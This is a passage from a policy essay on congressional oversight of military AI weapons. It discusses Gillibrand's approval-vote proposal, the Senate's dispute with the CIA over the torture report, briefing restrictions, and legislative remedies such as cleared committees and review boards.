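The drafting is also contradictory, because the resolution must name the weapon and its mission, but the bill prescribes a text with room only for the date of the secretary's request. With that wording, members who had not read the classified annex might hardly know what they were approving.

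The annex does not have to include test results. Because the bill bans developing these weapons as well as using them, the secretary may have to seek Congress's approval before there is a weapon to test, in which case Congress would be voting on a design. A better procedure would have two votes, one to permit development and another after a review board had published its main findings and given the rest to a committee with security clearance.

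In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself. Gillibrand's resolution seems to meet this requirement because it would pass both chambers and go to the president, like an ordinary law. The RAIDA Act is much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it would let a single committee block an exemption for an unmonitored weapon. Opponents of Gillibrand's bill could still argue that requiring Congress to approve a specific mission interferes with the president's role as commander in chief. Having Congress approve only the weapon and the general limits on its use would reduce that risk.

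A legislature's control depends heavily on whether it needs votes to stop an action or the executive needs votes to proceed. According to Just Security, since *Chadha* Congress has needed a supermajority to overcome a president's veto when it tries to end a military operation. Congress faced the same problem in 2019, when it passed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. Gillibrand's procedure would keep a weapon out of service unless Congress acted, so the department would have to secure the votes.

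The practical objections are stronger. A crowded calendar could delay a useful weapon for reasons unrelated to its safety. Party loyalty might decide the vote, especially if most members could not read the evidence. Because senators could not amend the resolution, they could not approve a weapon for use in the desert but forbid it in towns. The bill also does not specify how much a weapon's software may change during the three years before the weapon needs a new vote.

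### The Senate's dispute with the CIA

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. It put them on a separate computer network in a building in Virginia and agreed to reserve part of the network for the committee's staff. Contractors read each document before the staff could see it. The staff eventually received more than six million pages, though the White House held back about 9,400 documents while it considered whether they were privileged.

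In 2010, around 900 documents disappeared from the staff's part of the network. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that the CIA had first denied removing them, then blamed its contractors and the White House, and finally apologised.

The staff had also found an internal CIA study, known as the Panetta Review, that agreed with some of their most critical findings. When the CIA formally disputed those findings in 2013, the staff took a partly blacked-out printout of the study to their Senate office. CIA employees then searched the committee's files to find out how the staff had obtained it. The agency's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been a lawyer for the interrogation programme, and the committee's report named him more than 1,600 times.

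In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network. John Brennan, the CIA's director, apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted neither side.

Publishing the report took almost as long as researching it. The committee approved the report in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to publish a summary. Negotiations over deletions lasted until 9 December, when the committee released about 500 pages. Republicans took control of the Senate the following month, and the new chair, Richard Burr, asked the government to return its copies of the full report. If the negotiations had lasted a few more weeks, the summary might never have appeared. The full text, about 6,700 pages, is still secret.

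In 2009 most Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee withdrew from its study of CIA interrogations, and they later criticised the staff for not interviewing the CIA officers involved. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, but the committee's report would have been more convincing with them. The report still helped lead Congress to limit government interrogators in 2015 to the methods in an army manual, which does not allow waterboarding.

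The CIA could interfere because it owned the computers. A weapons board should store its evidence on its own network, and its statute should make it an offence for the ministry to enter that network without permission. The statute could also set a deadline for objections to publication, perhaps 60 days. After that, a judge or a cleared committee would decide on the disputed passages, and the rest of the report would be published.

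### Members who cannot ask for help or speak

In 2003 the White House told Senator Jay Rockefeller about a secret surveillance programme but did not let him discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public learned of the letter only after the press revealed the programme in 2005. A senator who had to evaluate a neural network from a summary of its test results, without help from staff, would probably find it even harder.

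Governments still exclude legislative staff from some classified briefings. The Intercept's *Pentagon Barred Senior House Staffers From Briefing on Venezuela Boat Strike* (2025) describes one case from the American campaign against alleged drug boats. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefed congressional leaders on a strike that had killed two survivors of an earlier attack. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the briefing "very unsatisfying" (AP, 2025). A good briefing can answer questions quickly, but members who leave without documents have little to check the answers against.

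The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. Few members have followed him, since their colleagues can expel them or take away their committee seats, and most do not want to reveal real secrets.

### Remedies that legislatures have tried

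A 2010 US law made it a little harder to hide covert action from most members of the congressional intelligence committees. When the president briefs only the Gang of Eight, the other committee members must now receive a general description of the action and notice that their leaders were told more. They can then ask their leaders whether the restricted briefing is still justified.

Congress has also used Hegseth's travel budget as leverage to obtain records. Last year's defence legislation threatened to cut it by a quarter unless he supplied videos of the boat strikes and the orders behind them. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the Senate committee's next bill would withhold 75 percent until the Pentagon handed over the unedited videos and its full investigation of the school strike in Minab. The House committee's version had no such cut. Cutting the travel budget affects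 the secretary personally without taking equipment from troops. The smaller penalty had evidently not been enough, because the committee was still asking for the unedited videos.

Funding powers cannot solve the problem of a majority friendly to the president. The president's party controlled both chambers in 2026, and its members had political reasons to avoid an embarrassing inquiry. They did not always act on those reasons, since the travel penalty came from a committee with a Republican chair. A weapons statute could address the problem by following the German defence committee and letting a quarter of the members of a security-cleared committee ask the board for an investigation. The board would need the right to refuse frivolous requests.

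Technical help is easier to provide. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office later expanded its science and technology staff, but a cleared committee would still need people who could work on a particular weapon at short notice. A review board could lend the committee engineers for closed hearings. Members would also need a few cleared advisers of their own so that they could question the board as well as the ministry.

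### The case for limits on what legislators see

Governments have good reasons not to show a committee the targets of a planned attack. Every additional person who knows about the attack could reveal it by accident, and allies may share less intelligence if they expect politicians to read it. According to the Australian Parliamentary Library, Australia's defence department raised these concerns with a parliamentary inquiry and added that decisions to deploy forces must be quick and flexible.

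Advance knowledge can also weaken later criticism. Legislators who approved an operation share the blame if it goes wrong, so they have a motive to defend it. Norway deals with this by having its committee review most decisions afterwards and by forbidding the services to consult it. Gillibrand's vote raises the same concern, since a member who had approved a weapon might be reluctant to investigate it.

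Operational secrecy does not justify withholding a weapon's error rates from a cleared committee. A committee can learn that a classifier raises too many false alarms in towns without knowing which town the armed forces plan to attack. The case for secrecy is also weaker once an operation is over. A law could let commanders keep current targets secret but require that a cleared committee receive, within 90 days, the full records of any strike that reportedly killed civilians. Under that rule, Congress would have had the records of the Minab strike by the end of May 2026.
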